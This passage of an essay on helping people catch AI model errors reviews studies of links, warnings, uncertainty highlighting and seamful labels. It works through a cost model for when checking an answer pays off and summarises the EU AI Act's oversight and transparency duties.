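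Of the 308 people who had links, 189 never clicked on one, while 45 clicked every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. People who clicked still got most of these questions wrong, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

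Links can also reassure people who never open them. Some participants said an answer was more believable simply because it had sources. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links might therefore do harm. An invented reference, like those ChatGPT and Bard produced in 2023, could make a false claim look better supported.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that could have warned people of the error. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People followed wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent.

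This is a small breakdown of the kind Heidegger described, since the answer itself gives the reader a reason to stop. But the contradictions arose by chance on three questions, which may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. That would help with an email that gives a meeting's day as Tuesday in one line and Thursday in the next, but not with one that gives the same wrong day in both.

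### Warnings and stated doubt

The easiest remedy is a standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes, but the evidence that this works is poor. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in the journal *Medical Education*; according to its title, ChatGPT's warnings "fail". Bo and colleagues found that a similar notice, which told people to verify the advice and adapt it to their own problem, didn't significantly improve their performance.

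The same people also estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. The notice made them adjust their estimates less towards the model's, but their final estimates were no more accurate. Caution helps only if people apply it more to bad advice than to good. Bo and colleagues also expect people to learn to ignore a notice that never changes, and suggest that such a notice may work best for new or occasional users.

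A notice that appears only when the model is unsure should be more useful than one that is always shown, and its wording seems to matter. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) cite research which found that "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty had a smaller effect.

A program can also display uncertainty about individual words. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If it gave "Tuesday" a probability of 0.9, the program can display an uncertainty of 0.1. For a word made of several pieces, Villavicencio and colleagues took the geometric mean of the pieces' probabilities, p, and displayed 1 − p. They coloured more uncertain words a darker red.

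In one study, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw uncertainty shown as words in shades of red, another as a single score for the whole answer, and a third as a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. A fourth group saw no indication of uncertainty. Everyone could open links and search the web.

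The coloured words made people *more* likely to agree with the model. The diagram made them less likely to check other sources, perhaps because some of the checking seemed to have been done already. The diagram and the single score made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The questions were hard, so people who became suspicious may still have been unable to find the right answer.

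Bo and colleagues also highlighted uncertain words and found no significant improvement in performance. They used strong red for words with a probability below about 37 per cent and pink for those below about 61 per cent.

These probabilities measure how likely each word is to come next, according to the model, not whether the sentence is true. A model might split the probability between "doctor" and "physician" when either would do. It might also give "Tuesday" a high probability because an old message in the conversation gives that day, though somebody has since moved the meeting. The writer would see a harmless word in red and the wrong day in plain type. A reader could reasonably take plain type as a sign of certainty, which may be why the colours increased agreement. As an alternative, Bo and colleagues mention highlighting words that people are likely to edit.

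### Showing the seams, and marking the assistant's words

Designers could also base warnings on how a system works and where it is likely to fail. For example, a program can record whether it opened the calendar, even if it can't determine whether a date is right. Upol Ehsan and colleagues developed this idea in *Seamful XAI* (2022), which applies seamful design to AI explanations. They ask the people who build and use a system to imagine how it could go wrong, trace each failure to a gap in how the system was made or where it operates, and decide which gaps to show users.

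One such gap in the email assistant is that it takes dates from old messages when it has no access to the calendar. A small label beside the date could read "from an email of 3 March". The writer would know the date might have changed and could check it with one click. She would see few labels, because most sentences wouldn't need one.

Ehsan and colleagues tried their process with 43 AI practitioners and users, and reported that it helped participants foresee harms and the reasons for them. This is evidence that the process produces useful ideas, but it doesn't show that people who see the resulting labels catch more errors. Designers can label only the gaps they have thought of, and finding those gaps takes time before release.

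Marking the assistant's words in a draft is simpler still, because the program has a record of which suggestions the writer accepted. If she accepted four sentences in a long email, she could reread those four before sending it. But the marks don't show which words are likely to be wrong. If the assistant wrote the whole email, every sentence would be marked, and she would have to check them all.

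The colour marking the assistant's words is also hard to maintain. If the assistant writes "I can meet you on Tuesday at noon" and the writer changes "noon" to "two", the program has to decide whether the sentence is still the assistant's. The colour may vanish when she pastes the text into another program, and she would want to remove it before a client saw the text. It is still unknown whether the colour would help her catch more wrong dates.

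### When a check is worth the time

The remedies differ in how much checking they require, so it helps to work out how much is worthwhile. As an invented example, suppose an assistant gives a user 100 answers, 5 of which are wrong. She loses 60 minutes to each error she doesn't catch. Checking an answer takes 2 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors.

If she never checks, she loses 300 minutes to the 5 errors. If she checks everything, she spends 200 minutes checking and loses another 60 to the one error she misses on average, for a total of 260. Checking everything therefore saves her only 40 minutes.

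Now suppose the assistant flags doubtful answers, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones and 11 of the 95 right ones. If she checks only the 15 flagged answers, she spends 30 minutes and catches 3.2 errors on average. She loses another 108 minutes to the 1.8 errors she misses, for a total of 138 minutes, about half the total when she checks everything.

To see why, suppose an answer has a probability p of being wrong. Checking it saves p × 0.8 × 60 minutes on average and costs 2 minutes, so the two are equal when

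p = 2 / (0.8 × 60) ≈ 4.2%

Checking an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong is above a threshold, which here is just under 5 per cent. The average answer is barely above it, at 5 per cent. Of the flagged answers, 4 in 15 are wrong (about 27 per cent), compared with 1 in 85 of the others (about 1.2 per cent). The flag is useful because it separates the answers worth checking from the rest.

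When only 1 answer in 100 is wrong, the total is 60 minutes if she checks nothing and 212 if she checks everything. With a flag that catches the same share of wrong answers as before and wrongly marks the same share of right ones, she checks about 12 answers and the total is about 46 minutes.

| What she checks | 5 wrong in 100 | 1 wrong in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 minutes | 60 minutes |
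| Everything | 260 minutes | 212 minutes |
| Only flagged answers | 138 minutes | about 46 minutes |

As assistants improve, checking every answer becomes a poor use of time, and even a good flag saves little. In the last column, the flag saves 14 minutes per 100 answers compared with checking none. It would save nothing if each check took a little over three minutes instead of two.

These sums leave out several things that could change the result:

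- **Broken concentration.** If she needs another 5 minutes after each check to pick up her train of thought, the flagged answers in the first example cost 213 minutes instead of 138, and checking everything costs 760. A check then pays only if the answer has at least a 15 per cent chance of being wrong.
- **Ignored flags.** Most flags in the example are false alarms, and she may learn to ignore them. If she checks only a third of them, the total rises to about 246 minutes.
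- **Grave errors.** An average of 60 minutes can hide a rare disaster. If a mistake would cost 100 hours, checking is worthwhile even when only about 1 answer in 2,400 is wrong.
- **Confident errors.** If the flag catches only 1 of the 5 wrong answers because the model shows no doubt about the others, the total is 276 minutes. That is worse than checking everything.

The last problem may be the hardest to solve. The example assumes a flag that catches four errors in five, but in the studies, the coloured words didn't reliably improve accuracy. The label showing where a date came from might do better, since it doesn't depend on the model's confidence estimates.

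### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with both checking and noticing AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants or banks use to assess credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

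Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much, particularly when it gives information or recommendations for people's decisions. A provider might try to do this with an on-screen warning, but the studies of warnings suggest that people can know an assistant makes mistakes and still follow it when it does, so awareness alone is a weak standard. The requirement that people can effectively oversee the system is more demanding, and a provider could test it by planting errors and counting how many of them overseers catch.

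These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law had postponed them. They are due to apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary email assistant would usually fall outside Article 14.

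Article 50 applies more widely. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty mainly protects people who might mistake a chatbot for a person, and would do little for the email writer, who knows she has an assistant.

Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt. The mark needn't be visible to a reader, so it wouldn't remind the writer which sentences to check. A separate rule requires people who publish AI-generated text about matters of public interest to disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.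 This exception relies on the reviewer actually checking the text.

### Smooth at some times and open at others

The Act contains little about when a system should attract its user's attention. Andrada and colleagues discuss this more fully. They recommend making AI systems both smooth to use and to some degree open to inspection. They point out that people don't want to check working equipment constantly, and that some hidden workings are acceptable for the sake of fluent action. But they worry about systems whose users can neither see nor change how their choices are being shaped, so they want people to be able to customise the systems they use.

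An email assistant could let the writer choose when it interrupts her. She might ask it to question every date and sum of money but ignore greetings. She would make this choice once, when she had time to think about it, and the assistant could then work through most of an email without interrupting her. Her choice would suit her work better than a rule the company set for everyone. However, she would have to know which errors are likely and serious, and many people never change default settings.

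An assistant could also prompt users to check its output when their behaviour suggests they are relying on it too much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 2026 study in which 77 people used a language model with planted misinformation to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task at the start, while those who relied on it less read the task carefully. An assistant could therefore ask users to check a whole paragraph if they paste it within seconds of receiving it. But people also copy quickly when they already know the text is right, and some would object to an assistant that monitors how carefully they read.

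*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise calls for "friction at critical decision points". For the email writer, the obvious point is just before she presses send. She has finished writing, so a question about the date would interrupt her less than it would mid-sentence, and she can still correct the date. For the clinic's developer, it is just before the script changes the appointments.

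This is close to Wheeler's middle course, in which people notice a tool and keep using it skilfully, as they do with a road sign. Naeem and Hauser object that he doesn't explain how to find the right point between unnoticed and intrusive. The break-even rate helps to locate it. An assistant should ask for attention when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss a check would prevent, is greater than the loss from the interruption. That point differs between tasks and changes as assistants improve.

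The studies only partly support Wheeler's idea. Forcing people to decide first, one of the more intrusive methods, reduced how often they followed the AI to the wrong ingredient, but it stopped them from working fluently and didn't improve their overall results. Warnings and coloured words are more like road signs because people can read past them, but they did little good, and the colours may have done harm. Links come closest to what Wheeler wanted. People could ignore them or open them without leaving the task for long, and with links, they followed fewer wrong answers and more right ones. But Wheeler's driver can question a sign because she already knows something about the city, while most participants lacked the knowledge that the links supplied.

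None of these studies can show whether the effect would last. Participants used an unfamiliar system for an hour or less, often one that was wrong half the time, so they had little chance to stop noticing either the assistant or its warnings. An office worker who has used the same assistant for a year may no longer notice the links either. To find out, researchers would have to follow people at work for months and compare how many errors they catch in the first week and the last.
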